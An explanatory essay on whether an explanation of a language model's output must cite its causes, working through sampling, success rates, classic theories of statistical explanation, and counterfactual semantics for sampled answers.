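# Must an explanation of a generative model's output cite its causes?

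## How a generative model produces an output, and what "why" can ask

A generative model is a trained computer system that produces text, images or other content from an input. The best known are large language models, which run chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. People ask them about medicine, law and homework, and may want to know why the model gave a particular answer and whether to believe it. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over what an answer to a "why" question must contain, including whether an explanation of an event must mention its causes. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have a related dispute over whether a source's record of being right is enough to make trusting it reasonable. Generative models bring the two disputes together because the causes of their outputs are hard to inspect, while their records are fairly easy to compile.

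### From prompt to answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

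Suppose someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The software puts the question after any earlier conversation and a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the user does not normally see. It splits the whole text into tokens and converts each token into an embedding, a list of at least several hundred numbers that represents the token inside the network. The embeddings then pass through the layers of a neural network, a large arrangement of small computing units that multiply their inputs by numbers called weights. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give the four probabilities above. The program picks a token, perhaps "Charles",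 adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, where "Darwin" should now have a high probability. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the response.

The program could take the most probable token every time, and then the same text would always lead to the same continuation. Jurafsky and Martin report that this makes for generic and repetitive prose, so most systems sample instead, drawing the next token at random according to the computed probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities by dividing every score by the temperature before the softmax step. At a temperature of 1, the word "all" keeps its probability of 0.44. At 0.1 it rises to 0.95, which is close to always taking the most probable token, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, close to an even chance among the four words.

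Training sets the weights that the network uses to produce its output. In pretraining, the longest stage, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and a loss function scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If that token was "all", a network that gave it a probability of 0.44 has a loss of about 0.82, and one that gave it 0.08 has a loss of about 2.53. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, on pairs of responses where a person or another model preferred one, and on problems with checkable answers, such as sums, where correct responses are rewarded. A conversation after training changes the network's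 input but not its weights.

### The causes of an output, and its success rate

A causal antecedent of an output is an earlier event or state that helped to cause it. For a language model there are four kinds:

- the prompt and context, which take in the system prompt and every token generated so far;
- the internal computation that leads from those tokens to a set of probabilities;
- the random draw;
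- the training history, which acts on today's answer through the weights it left behind.

Different causal explanations of the same output can be compatible. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis gives the example of a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver. If one person calls the tyre "the cause" and another blames the upbringing that made the driver reckless, Lewis thinks they disagree only about which part of the causal history matters most for the inquiry at hand. Similarly, an engineer who blames a badly worded system prompt for a model's sentence and a colleague who blames the training data can both be right.

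An investigator can test whether a factor made a difference by intervening on it, which means changing it while holding the others fixed. Anyone with access to a chatbot can reword a prompt, but intervening on the internal computation takes more equipment. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes one such intervention at Anthropic, which he heads. Researchers found the pattern of activity inside a version of Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

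Interventions give evidence for counterfactuals, which are statements about what would or might have happened had something been different. For language models, the general form of the question in Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* is what the output might have been if the prompt had been different, given that a certain prompt led to a certain output. The word "might" is needed because the random draw means one prompt can lead to many outputs. An output that depends partly on chance can still have causes, because a cause in Lewis's sense need not guarantee its effect. It is enough that the effect would have been much less probable without it.

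A success rate is the share of a model's outputs on some class of tasks that are correct, which makes it a different sort of thing from any of these antecedents. To measure it, a tester collects questions that the developer did not use in training, has people write down the right answers, runs the model and counts the matches. Because the rate compares outputs with the truth, it can change when nothing about the model does. For example, a model's success rate on questions about who holds which public office drops when a new government takes over, even though nobody has touched the weights, the prompts or the sampling. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* makes a related point about models in science.

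The paper (2026) judges reliability only by whether a model's outputs match those of the phenomenon it models. Two models that match perfectly therefore count as equally reliable, and their reliability does not show how the phenomenon is organised.

### Four questions in the same words

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and the model outputs "Canberra". The network gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90 and "Sydney" 0.08, and the model answered 960 of 1,000 questions correctly on a test about capitals. The user then asks, "Why did it say that?"

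The user may want to know why the model produced this output on this occasion. The prompt asked for Australia's capital, the network processed those tokens and gave "Canberra" a 90% probability, and the random draw selected it. With the same prompt and weights, a different draw might have led to "Sydney".

Or the user may be asking why the model tends to give such outputs. This question is about a pattern over many runs, so the answer leaves out the random sampling in any single run and focuses on training. The training text presumably contained many sentences that name Canberra as the capital, and gradient descent adjusted the weights to make that continuation probable.

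Why the output was correct is a separate question, and any answer must refer to Australia. The output was correct because Canberra is the capital. A fuller answer would connect that fact with the output by explaining that Australia put its government in Canberra, people wrote about it, and their writing ended up in the training data. This connection is worth asking for because a model that answered "Canberra" to every question containing the word "Australia" would also have been right this time, but would be wrong if asked for the largest city.

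Lastly, the user may want a reason to believe the answer. The 960 out of 1,000 is at least relevant to this, and reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, would give it a large role. An atlas is also relevant, even if it played no part in producing the output.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel separated "explanation-seeking" why-questions, which normally assume that something is so and ask how it came about, from "reason-seeking" or epistemic ones, which ask for grounds to believe that it is so. He also held that any adequate answer to an explanation-seeking question supplies potential grounds for believing what it explains. But a good causal account of a chatbot's output doesn't by itself settle whether to trust that output. If a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a complete causal account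 of the exchange gives grounds for believing that the model produced the word "Canberra", which nobody doubts. The account bears on whether Canberra is the capital only if it also shows that the output depended, by some route, on the facts about Australia.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim under test has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that every explanation of a single output must cite its causes. The weak version is that a success rate alone never explains a single output. Both are about why an output occurred, not whether to believe it. Anyone who accepts the strong version should also accept the weak one, as long as a success rate is not itself information about causes. Someone could accept only the weak version, though, by holding that some outputs have non-causal explanations, perhaps mathematical ones, but that a success rate is never one of them.

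Lewis defends a version of the strong claim for events in general: "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". This standard is broad enough to include naming a cause, describing the kind of process at work, or just reporting that a suspected cause was absent. Lewis even finds a little explanatory content in the old joke about the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. The doctor's remark at least rules out the possibility that opium is inert and somebody secretly gives each patient a real sleeping drug.

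This generosity is a problem for the weak claim. "The model is right about capitals 96 percent of the time" looks much like the doctor's remark, since it suggests that something in the model is responsible for the good answers. But the rate would have been the same if the draw had produced "Sydney", so it hardly accounts for "Canberra". A high score can also have other causes, such as test questions leaking into the training data. The suggestion may come less from the percentage than from a background assumption that high scores have a stable cause inside the model, in which case the rate does not explain anything on its own.

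### Why people reach for the success rate

Citing the causes of an output is hard, which is why people often offer a percentage instead. The usual name for this obstacle is epistemic opacity, a term the philosopher Paul Humphreys used in a 2004 book on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense of the term. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. In a mathematical proof, the relevant elements are the steps that help to justify the theorem, though Humphreys allows that readers may disagree about whether a step is relevant or too trivial to matter.

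Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice. This description fits language models at least as well. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication for each. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need nearly thirteen thousand years to produce a single token. The difficulty is the amount of calculation rather than secrecy, since Meta published the weights. Even the finished arithmetic would not help much, because it would not show which multiplications mattered to the answer.

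Training is opaque as well. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) cite the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference-opacity, not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opacity, not knowing why its weights have the values they do. One can be present without the other. For example, a researcher might trace the route from "Australia" to "Canberra" inside a network without knowing which training documents produced it.

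Researchers have made generative models less opaque. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one mid-sized model. Its researchers could also trace how the word "Dallas" in a question about a state capital activated a feature for Texas, which led to "Austin". Although developers knew a model's success rate, Amodei wrote in 2025 that they still could not say, at a specific or precise level, why it chooses certain words over others, or why it sometimes errs "despite usually being accurate".

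Asking a model to explain its output is easier than finding the causes, but the explanation may not report them. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the reasoning a model writes out can be a valid path to the answer without being the computation that produced it. Such an account is plausible but not faithful, meaning that it doesn't correctly report what the model relied on.

A model's success rate can give someone a reason to believe an output, but it doesn't explain why the model produced it. Testers need only outputs and an answer key to measure the rate, so they can do this even when the model's weights are secret, and buyers and regulators can compare the results. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method without examining its inner workings, provided that other methods supply independent checks. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*,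 holds that a belief in an algorithm's output is justified if a reliable algorithm produced it. Both arguments are about when to believe an output. Suppose a doctor asks why a diagnostic model named this disease for this patient, and the vendor replies that the model is right in 96 percent of cases. The doctor may now have a reason to take the diagnosis seriously, but still does not know whether the model responded to the blood test, the patient's age or a typing error in the notes.

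## Can a rate explain a single event? The paresis case

Paresis is a brain disease that can follow syphilis many years after infection. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, and most of them never do. Salmon, a philosopher of science, puts the share who do at about 25 percent. A doctor who says that a patient has paresis because of untreated syphilis seems to have explained the illness. Yet anyone who had known only about the untreated syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Michael Scriven used the example in 1959 to argue that a good explanation of an event need not be a good basis for predicting it.

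A chatbot's success rate raises the opposite puzzle. The fact that a model is right 95 percent of the time is an excellent basis for predicting that its next answer will be right, but it is unclear whether it explains anything. If a figure of 25 percent can be part of a good explanation, the size of a percentage can't be what makes it explanatory.

### Hempel's schema

Hempel held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected, given certain facts and at least one law. Where the law has no exceptions, the event follows with certainty. For laws that give only a probability, he proposed what he called inductive-statistical explanation, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

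- The probability that something is G, given that it is F, is r, or P(G | F) = r.
- The individual b is F.
- Therefore, with probability r, b is G.

The number r must be close to 1. In Hempel's main example, John Jones quickly gets over a streptococcus infection. He took penicillin, and nearly everyone with such an infection who takes penicillin recovers quickly.

Some strains resist penicillin, though. If Jones had one of these, his chance of a quick recovery was close to 0, and a second argument of the same form, also with true premises, supports the conclusion that he did not recover quickly. Two deductive arguments with true premises can never have contradictory conclusions. To rule out such conflicts between statistical explanations, Hempel added a requirement of maximal specificity. If what people know at the time puts Jones in a narrower class, such as patients with a resistant strain,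 the probability of recovery in that class must also be r. A statistical explanation can therefore become unacceptable when people learn more.

The first premise must also be a law, not a tally of past cases. Hempel illustrates this with a four-sided die. Saying that the die has a 1/4 probability of landing on a certain side ascribes a disposition to it, and this can be true even if someone destroys the die before it is ever thrown.

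For paresis, r is 0.25, so the premises support, with a probability of 0.75, the conclusion that the patient does not have the disease. Hempel replied that syphilis does not explain paresis by itself, because paresis so rarely follows it. Untreated syphilis is a necessary condition for paresis, but a necessary condition need not explain anything. Otherwise one could explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes by saying that he had bought a ticket. Hempel argued similarly that having pneumonia, which most patients survive, does not explain a patient's death from it. The patient's old age, weakness and very severe case might explain the death, but they would also have been a basis for predicting it.

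Hempel regarded statistical explanations as complete in their own way, not as failed deductions, so his reply does not rest on a belief that every event has a sufficient cause. But he insisted that an explanation must make the event highly probable. *Probable Explanation* (Mellor, 1976) accepts most of the critics' objections to Hempel but keeps this requirement, and adds that the probability must be objective. For example, a fair coin has a high chance of landing tails at least once in ten tosses, and this chance, unlike people's expectations about the coin, can explain why it did.

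### Improbable events and factors that make a difference

Ten tosses of a fair coin also show a problem with requiring a high probability. The chance of at least one tail is 1,023 in 1,024, but any particular sequence, such as two heads followed by eight tails, has a chance of only 1 in 1,024, and one such sequence must occur. Richard Jeffrey argued in 1969 that we understand the improbable results of a chance process just as well as the probable ones. In both cases, the explanation describes the process and the probabilities of its possible results, and there is nothing more to know about why this result occurred, though a high probability would also have given us a reason to expect it.

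Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replaced high probability with statistical relevance as the criterion for explanation. A factor C is statistically relevant to a result B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). In his best-known example, John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth-control pills for a year and has not become pregnant. Every man who takes the pills avoids pregnancy, but the pills do not explain this, because a man's probability of becoming pregnant is 0 with or without them. Untreated syphilis, by contrast, raises the probability of paresis from near 0 in the general population to about 0.25.

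A high recovery rate is weak evidence for a treatment for the same reason. People who take vitamin C for a cold nearly always recover within a week, but so do people who take nothing. Salmon pointed out that researchers need a control group to find out whether a treatment works. A treatment with a low recovery rate may still help if the rate without it is even lower.

A full explanation on this account divides the original class by every relevant factor, until no further division would change the probabilities, and then places the case in one of the resulting groups. The explanation doesn't have to raise the event's probability. Suppose one coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. Someone picks one of the two at random, tosses it and gets heads, and then learns that it was the coin biased towards tails. The probability of heads has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, but Salmon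 still counts the result as explained, since improbable things happen with a certain frequency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that the same facts would have explained tails equally well, a consequence many find odd. It also raises the more radical possibility that a statistical theory explains only why an event had a certain probability, and never why the event happened.

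Statistical relevance is also not enough for explanation. A sudden drop in a barometer reading makes a storm more probable without explaining it. Salmon answered that the drop in atmospheric pressure "screens off" the barometer, which means that P(storm | pressure drop and barometer drop) = P(storm | pressure drop). The barometer does not screen off the pressure, because learning about the pressure drop still changes the probability of a storm for someone who knows only the reading. But statistics do not always determine what causes what. If B causes both A and C, the correlations among the three can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C. By 1984 Salmon had given up defining explanation by statistics alone and had turned to physical processes that transmit causal influence.

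Peter Railton's 1978 account keeps Hempel's deduction but changes its conclusion. A physicist starts from a theory of how atomic nuclei decay and derives a law that any nucleus of uranium-238 has a certain small probability of decaying in a given minute. This nucleus was uranium-238, so it had that probability. The physicist then adds, without deducing it, that the nucleus did decay. No step implies that the decay was to be expected, so the account allows any probability, however small. Salmon reports that an alpha particle strikes the energy barrier around a uranium nucleus about 10²¹ times a second, with about one chance in 10³⁸ of getting through each time.

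Railton's account requires the law to come from a theory of the mechanism. The 25 percent figure for paresis does not meet this requirement as long as it comes only from counting patients.

### Causes, interventions and contrasts

On Lewis's view, an explanation gives information about an event's causal history. Syphilis is part of the causal history of paresis, so citing it explains the disease, whatever percentage of people with syphilis develop paresis. Lewis did accept a restriction for chance events. When an atom decays, the causal history of the decay contains nothing that would have been absent if the atom had stayed intact. One can therefore explain why the atom decayed, but not why it decayed rather than staying intact.

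*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes the idea behind James Woodward's approach, which is that an explanation provides the resources for answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The difference has to come from an intervention. A causal model represents each variable as a function of others, and an intervention replaces one variable's function with a fixed value.

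This approach makes sense of the intuition behind Scriven's example. Nobody can confidently predict paresis from syphilis, but once the patient has paresis, the what-if question has a definite answer. If a doctor had cured the syphilis in time, the patient would not have developed paresis. The birth-control pills fail this test, since Jones would not have become pregnant without them either.

The lottery ticket passes this test, because the man could not have won without a ticket, so Hempel's complaint needs a different answer. Bas van Fraassen's work on contrast provides one. In his 1980 account, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor counts as an answer. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate the apple rather than something else.

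Van Fraassen applied this to a mayor with paresis. If the mayor's mother asks why he has the disease when her other children do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If someone asks why he has it when the other members of his country club do not, and every member has had untreated syphilis, there is no answer. Similarly, buying a lottery ticket does not explain why a man won rather than another ticket holder, which seems to be the question Hempel had in mind. But if the man's brother asks why he didn't win himself, a good answer is that he never bought a ticket.

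But the questioner's interests alone cannot determine what explains an event. Otherwise, a horoscope could explain a death to anyone who cared about horoscopes. Harding and colleagues repeat the objection that van Fraassen leaves the relevance relation unanalysed, even though the main task of a theory of explanation is to work out what makes a factor relevant.

Computer scientists have built related conditions into formal definitions of explanation. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies one such definition to software that labels pictures. Features of an image explain a label if they meet two main conditions. They must belong to an actual cause of the label, and fixing them must produce the same label in every situation under consideration. The second condition is even stricter than Hempel's high probability. Untreated syphilis would fail it as an explanation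 of paresis unless the situations under consideration covered only patients susceptible to paresis. But neither condition concerns how often the label occurs, and the paper uses the definition for rare outputs, such as a finding of a tumour.

### Explanations that leave out the actual causes

Elliott Sober argued in 1983 that some explanations work without identifying the actual causes. His example is Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce more sons tend to have more grandchildren, and the tendency to produce sons spreads. If females are scarce, the reverse happens. The population ends up near an even ratio from almost any starting point, so a biologist can explain the ratio without knowing where it started.

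Fisher's account explains a particular fact, the state of one population at one time, but it does not explain why a particular calf is female. A follower of Lewis can reply that the account still gives information about the population's causal history, since it describes the kind of process at work. Sober's case therefore threatens the strong claim, that every explanation of a single output must cite its causes, only if "citing causes" means identifying the actual ones. A similar explanation might work for generative models. If engineers could show that training on a certain body of text leads to the answer "Canberra" from almost any initial weights, they would have explained, without tracing the path that training took, why the model tends to give that answer.

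Marc Lange's "really statistical" explanations rely even less on causes. His standard example is regression to the mean. Suppose pupils take two tests whose scores have the same spread and are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.5. A pupil's expected distance from the average on the second test is then half the distance on the first, so pupils who scored 2 standard deviations above the average on the first test will score, on average, only 1 above it on the second. This drop doesn't require bad teaching between the tests. Lange holds that the imperfect correlation itself explains the drop, and that details about what caused the scores would add nothing to this explanation.

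Regression to the mean can also explain facts about success rates. If a company tries twenty similar models on a short test and buys the one with the top score, that model will probably do worse on the next test, because luck probably helped it come first. Here one statistical fact explains another with no mention of particular causes, and none of these accounts comes closer to explaining something by percentages alone. But it explains only the drop in the score, not why the model gave a certain answer to question 7.

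### Three kinds of rate

Suppose a hospital has a language model read patients' notes and write a diagnosis for each patient. Staff could report three kinds of percentage about the model.

- The success rate is the familiar one: the model's diagnosis is right for 95 percent of the notes.
- An ordinary conditional frequency, P(Y | X), is the share of inputs with feature X that lead to output Y. The model writes "pneumonia" for 60 percent of notes that mention a portable X-ray machine and for 10 percent of the others.
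- A difference in rates under intervention is P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)), where "do" means that testers set the feature themselves. They add the portable machine to every note, then delete it from every note, and change nothing else. The model writes "pneumonia" for 31 percent of the notes with the machine and 30 percent without.

The 50-point gap between the ordinary frequencies has shrunk to one point. A likely reason is that staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move. These patients' notes also mention fever and breathlessness, and the model responds to those. In *Position*, Karimi (2026) draws the same distinction between observational queries, which concern associations in unmanipulated data, and interventional queries.

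The difference under intervention gives causal information because the testers changed only one thing. But it is an average over many notes, so it can hide opposite effects. Mentioning the machine might make "pneumonia" more likely for some patients and less likely for others. To explain one patient's diagnosis, the testers have to edit that patient's note. Even then, because the model samples its output, they may learn only what diagnosis it might have given for the edited note.

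Karimi goes further and argues that causal models are both sufficient and necessary for explaining AI systems. The argument supports this claim less than it seems to, because Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model. Someone who thinks Sober and Lange have found non-causal explanations would reject this definition.

### Changing the answer key

The model that answered "Canberra" got 960 of 1,000 questions about capitals right. If someone replaces the answer key with one that lists the wrong city for every country, but keeps the prompt, the weights and the random draw the same, the success rate falls from 96 percent to almost nothing and the output is still "Canberra". If someone changes the prompt, the weights or the draw instead, the output may change. By Woodward's test, the output depends on those three factors and not on the score. This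 holds for a test run after training, but a score used as a reward during training can change the weights, and through them later outputs.

The success rate can be put into the form of Hempel's schema, but it isn't the law that the schema requires. The argument would be that the model names the right capital with a probability of 0.96, the question was about Australia, and Canberra is Australia's capital, so with a probability of 0.96 the model will answer "Canberra". This gives the output in question a high probability, but the 0.96 is only a tally of 960 out of 1,000. The argument also has difficulty meeting the requirement of maximal specificity, because the model may do much worse on countries such as Australia, where the capital is not the largest city.

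Even a test score that met both conditions would be like the barometer, because the weights and prompt screen it off. If someone knows that the weights and prompt gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, they learn nothing more about the chance of that output from the score: P("Canberra" | weights, prompt and score) = P("Canberra" | weights and prompt).

A defender of the success rate can accept all this and still object that the rate gives information about a cause. Repainting the scale on a thermometer doesn't change the temperature of a room, but the reading is still information about the temperature, which may explain why an ice cube melted. Rudolf Carnap argued that how often a die lands on a certain face is a symptom of the die's physical state, much as the height of the mercury is a symptom of temperature. A score of 96 percent might likewise be a symptom of some competence in the model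 that helps to cause its correct answers. Salmon similarly conceded that a barometer reading seems to have genuine explanatory value for people who do not know the underlying causes.

A success rate can be a clue to causes, as this objection says. But a thermometer reading is informative because people know what makes the mercury rise, whereas a score of 96 percent could come from a grasp of geography or from leaked test questions. To find out which, testers might search the training data for the questions, or reword them and see whether the answers are still correct. These checks, rather than the score, would provide the causal information. Even if they showed that the model knows geography, that knowledge might have played no part in this answer, since the model could have copied "Canberra" from earlier in the conversation.

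The answer-key argument is limited to why the model produced the word "Canberra". Whether the answer was correct depends on the facts that the key is supposed to record, and success rates can help explain correctness if there is something to compare them with. Suppose the hospital assigns notes at random to an old model, which gets 70 percent right, and a new one, which gets 95 percent right. The choice of model then affects how often the diagnosis is correct, so switching models can be part of the explanation of a correct diagnosis, much as untreated syphilis is part of the explanation of paresis. But this explanation relies on how an intervention changes the rate of correct diagnoses. Without the old model's rate for comparison, the new model's 95 percent explains no more than John Jones's perfect record of avoiding pregnancy while taking the pills does.

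## One sampled answer, and what a different prompt would have changed

Suppose someone asks a language model, "What is your favourite colour?", and it answers "Blue". Beckers uses this exchange to ask what the model would have answered if the person had asked a different question on that occasion. Nobody can go back and ask the other question, so the obvious substitute is to ask it now.

Running the changed prompt now works well as a way to find out what the model would have answered if the temperature is 0. The program always takes the most probable token, so the prompt determines the output, at least approximately. At higher temperatures the program samples, so the changed prompt might get "green" on one run and "red" on the next, and it is hard to say that either is what the model would have answered. It is also unclear whether the actual answer, "blue", is evidence of what the model would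 have answered. Beckers holds that it is not, but in 2025 Chatzi and colleagues and, separately, Ravfogel and colleagues published methods that treat it as evidence.

### A new draw or the same draw

A hypothetical model can answer only blue, green or red, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the actual prompt. If the person had asked for its favourite colour in a garden, the probabilities would have been 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

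On what Beckers calls the simple semantics, finding out what the model might have answered just means running it on the changed prompt. Write x and y for the actual prompt and answer, and x* and y* for the imagined ones. Then

P*(y* | y, x, x*) = P(y* | x*).

The left side is the chance that the answer would have been y*, given everything that actually happened. The actual answer does not appear on the right side. If the model answered "blue", the chance that it would still have answered "blue" to the garden question is 0.2, and if it answered "red", the chance that it would still have answered "red" is 0.3.

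Beckers derives this from a causal model in which each token is a random variable caused by all the text before it. In this model, we can learn from an actual event only how a mechanism behaved given the causes it had, not how it would have behaved given others. Changing the prompt changes the causes of every token in the response, so nothing learned from the actual run applies to the new one.

The rival method treats the random draw as a separate cause, which can stay the same while the prompt changes. It samples with the Gumbel-max trick. For each word, the program takes the natural logarithm of the word's probability and adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the word with the highest total. Using this distribution ensures that the program picks each word as often as its probability requires. To find out what the model would have answered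 to the garden question, the program keeps the same three random numbers, puts in the new probabilities and checks which word has the highest total.

Changing the prompt lowers the logarithm for blue by 1.10 and raises the logarithms for green by 0.51 and red by 1.10. The noise stays fixed, so each color's total changes by the same amount as its logarithm.

- If the model answered "red", then red had the highest total. It gains more than either of the others, so it still has the highest total, and the chance that the model would still have answered "red" is 1.
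- If the model answered "blue", the calculation is easier in reverse. Blue loses ground to both other colours, so any noise that makes blue win under the changed prompt also made it win under the actual one. Blue wins under the changed prompt for 20 percent of all possible draws, and these all fall within the 60 percent for which it won originally. The chance that the model would still have answered "blue" is 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/3.

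The new prompt raises green's probability relative to blue's but lowers it relative to red's. The chance that green wins under both prompts is 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.6), or about 0.28. Here 2 is the larger of the two prompts' ratios of blue's probability to green's, and 0.6 is the larger of their ratios of red's to green's. Dividing by green's original probability of 0.3 gives 0.93, the chance that green would still win under the new prompt given that it won under the original.

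A natural argument for keeping the draw fixed is that typing a different question doesn't affect the random numbers. Similarly, if someone declines to bet on heads and the coin lands heads, most people would say that person would have won by betting, because declining the bet had no effect on the toss. Keeping the draw fixed also makes the change of prompt an ordinary intervention, whereas the simple semantics changes the draw as well.

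For this reason, the simple semantics can give odd results. Suppose the model answered "red", and adding a comma to the prompt would have left all three probabilities unchanged. On the simple semantics, the chance that it would have answered "red" with the comma is only 0.1. The comma seems to have made a large difference, but all of that difference comes from the second draw. Beckers gives a similar case in which an output is equally likely to be any of a thousand values for either of two inputs. With fixed Gumbel noise, the output would certainly have stayed the same if the input had changed, while on the simple semantics the chance of this is one in a thousand.

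But the noise is less like the coin than it seems, because the word a given draw produces depends on how the programmer wrote the sampler. Another way to sample is to divide a line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per word, each as long as the word's probability, and pick the word on which a random number falls. If the program lists the colours as blue, green, red, then red takes up the stretch from 0.9 to 1 under the actual prompt and from 0.7 to 1 under the changed one, so any number that gave "red" would give it again. If the program lists them as blue, red, green, then red takes up the stretch from 0.6 to 0.7 under the actual prompt, but green covers that whole stretch under the changed one. Reordering the list, with the model's probabilities unchanged, therefore lowers the chance that a "red" answer would have stayed "red" from 1 to 0.

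Beckers makes the general point with an even smaller model, one with a single binary input and a single binary output. Two deterministic descriptions of the model fit the observed probabilities equally well, but the probability of a particular counterfactual output is 0 under one and 1 under the other. No test of the model from outside could distinguish between them.

### Counterfactual stability

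The second ordering of the colours gives a strange result. The garden question triples the probability of red and raises that of green by only two thirds, yet it would have turned every "red" into "green". Counterfactual stability is the condition that rules this out. An answer y′ may replace the actual answer y only if the change of prompt multiplies its probability by more:

P(y′ | x*) / P(y′ | x) > P(y | x*) / P(y | x).

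For the garden question, these ratios are 1/3 for blue, 5/3 for green and 3 for red, so red or green may replace blue, only red may replace green, and nothing may replace red. The Gumbel-max method always satisfies the condition. Beckers reports that Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al. chose it for this practical advantage, not as a general theory of what counterfactuals about language models mean. Benz et al. later used shared noise to compare several models with fewer samples, since less of the difference between two models' answers is then due to chance.

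Stability does not account for everything the fixed-noise method implies. Either colour may replace blue, so stability has no bearing on the figure of 1/3. That figure comes from the Gumbel noise itself. Beckers objects to such extras as unmotivated, and proposes imposing stability directly, by striking out the forbidden answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The chance that the answer would have stayed the same then depends on the method as follows:

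| Actual answer | Simple semantics | Stability imposed directly | Fixed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Green | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Red | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

Imposing stability directly can give the wrong overall probability. Under this rule, the model can answer "blue" to the garden question only if it answered "blue" to the original prompt, which happens 60 percent of the time, and then with a probability of 0.2. Over many runs, the method therefore implies a 12 percent chance of "blue" for the garden question, although the model's actual probability is 20 percent. Holding the noise fixed always gives the correct total. Beckers offers the stability rule as a deliberate bias for particular purposes, so this mismatch does not refute it, but it is a reason not to read the middle column as a literal account of what might have happened.

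Beckers thinks a bias towards stability is harmful for some purposes, including counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual explanation of an output is a prompt very similar to the actual one that would have led to a very different output. The small difference between the prompts points to what mattered. A bias towards stability favours outputs that stay the same, which makes such prompts harder to find.

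For the answer "red", though, the stable verdict seems right. The actual wording made red less likely than the garden wording would have, so it would be odd to say that the model answered "red" because of how the person phrased the question. Beckers suggests the opposite kind of rule for finding explanations. It considers only outputs that are clearly different from the actual one and at least as probable under their own prompt as the actual output was under its prompt. For the colours, this rule allows both green and blue as alternatives to "red". But it allows no alternative to "blue", even though the actual wording made that answer more likely, because neither green at 0.5 nor red at 0.3 reaches blue's original 0.6.

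Many people who want an explanation can avoid the dispute by comparing probabilities. The actual wording made "blue" three times as likely as the garden wording would have, and "red" a third as likely. These figures are the same under both methods, and anyone who can run the model enough times can estimate them, even without access to its weights. The methods differ only on whether the wording changed the answer on this one occasion.

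### Does the draw explain an improbable answer?

Suppose the model answered "red", which had a probability of 0.1. If the draw were indeterministic, like the decay of an atom, Lewis's restriction would apply, and one could explain why the model answered "red" but not why it answered "red" rather than "blue".

Almost all computers are deterministic machines, however. The program gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which uses a starting value, called a seed, to compute a series of numbers that only look random. As Beckers notes, the seed may come from the time of day, the processor's clock or a value fixed in the code. Together, the prompt, the weights, the sampler and the seed guarantee the output. So if the answer had been "blue", something in the causal history would have been different. For example, if the program lists the colours as blue, green, red, the generator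 might have returned 0.93, whereas 0.5 would have made the answer "blue".

This explanation is true and complete, but it may be useless. The number 0.93 has no connection with colours, and the same number would have produced "blue" if the program had listed the colours in reverse order. Beckers imagines running a time-seeded system on a Tuesday. If the sampler's details count, the most likely answer to a different prompt depends on whether we also imagine that it was Wednesday. Beckers takes this as a reason to treat the draw as truly random and ignore how the machine produces it.

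That is sensible for someone who wants to understand the model, but an engineer may have a different interest. If the model answers "red" fifty times in a row, the generator is probably faulty, and the engineer needs to look at the seed. A stored seed also lets the engineer reproduce a rare failure. Even a user who never sees the seed can learn from being told that "red" was a one-in-ten draw, because it means the prompt may contain no special reason for that answer. This case doesn't refute the strong claim, since the full explanation cites only causes, but it does show that naming the last missing cause doesn't always help anyone understand the output.

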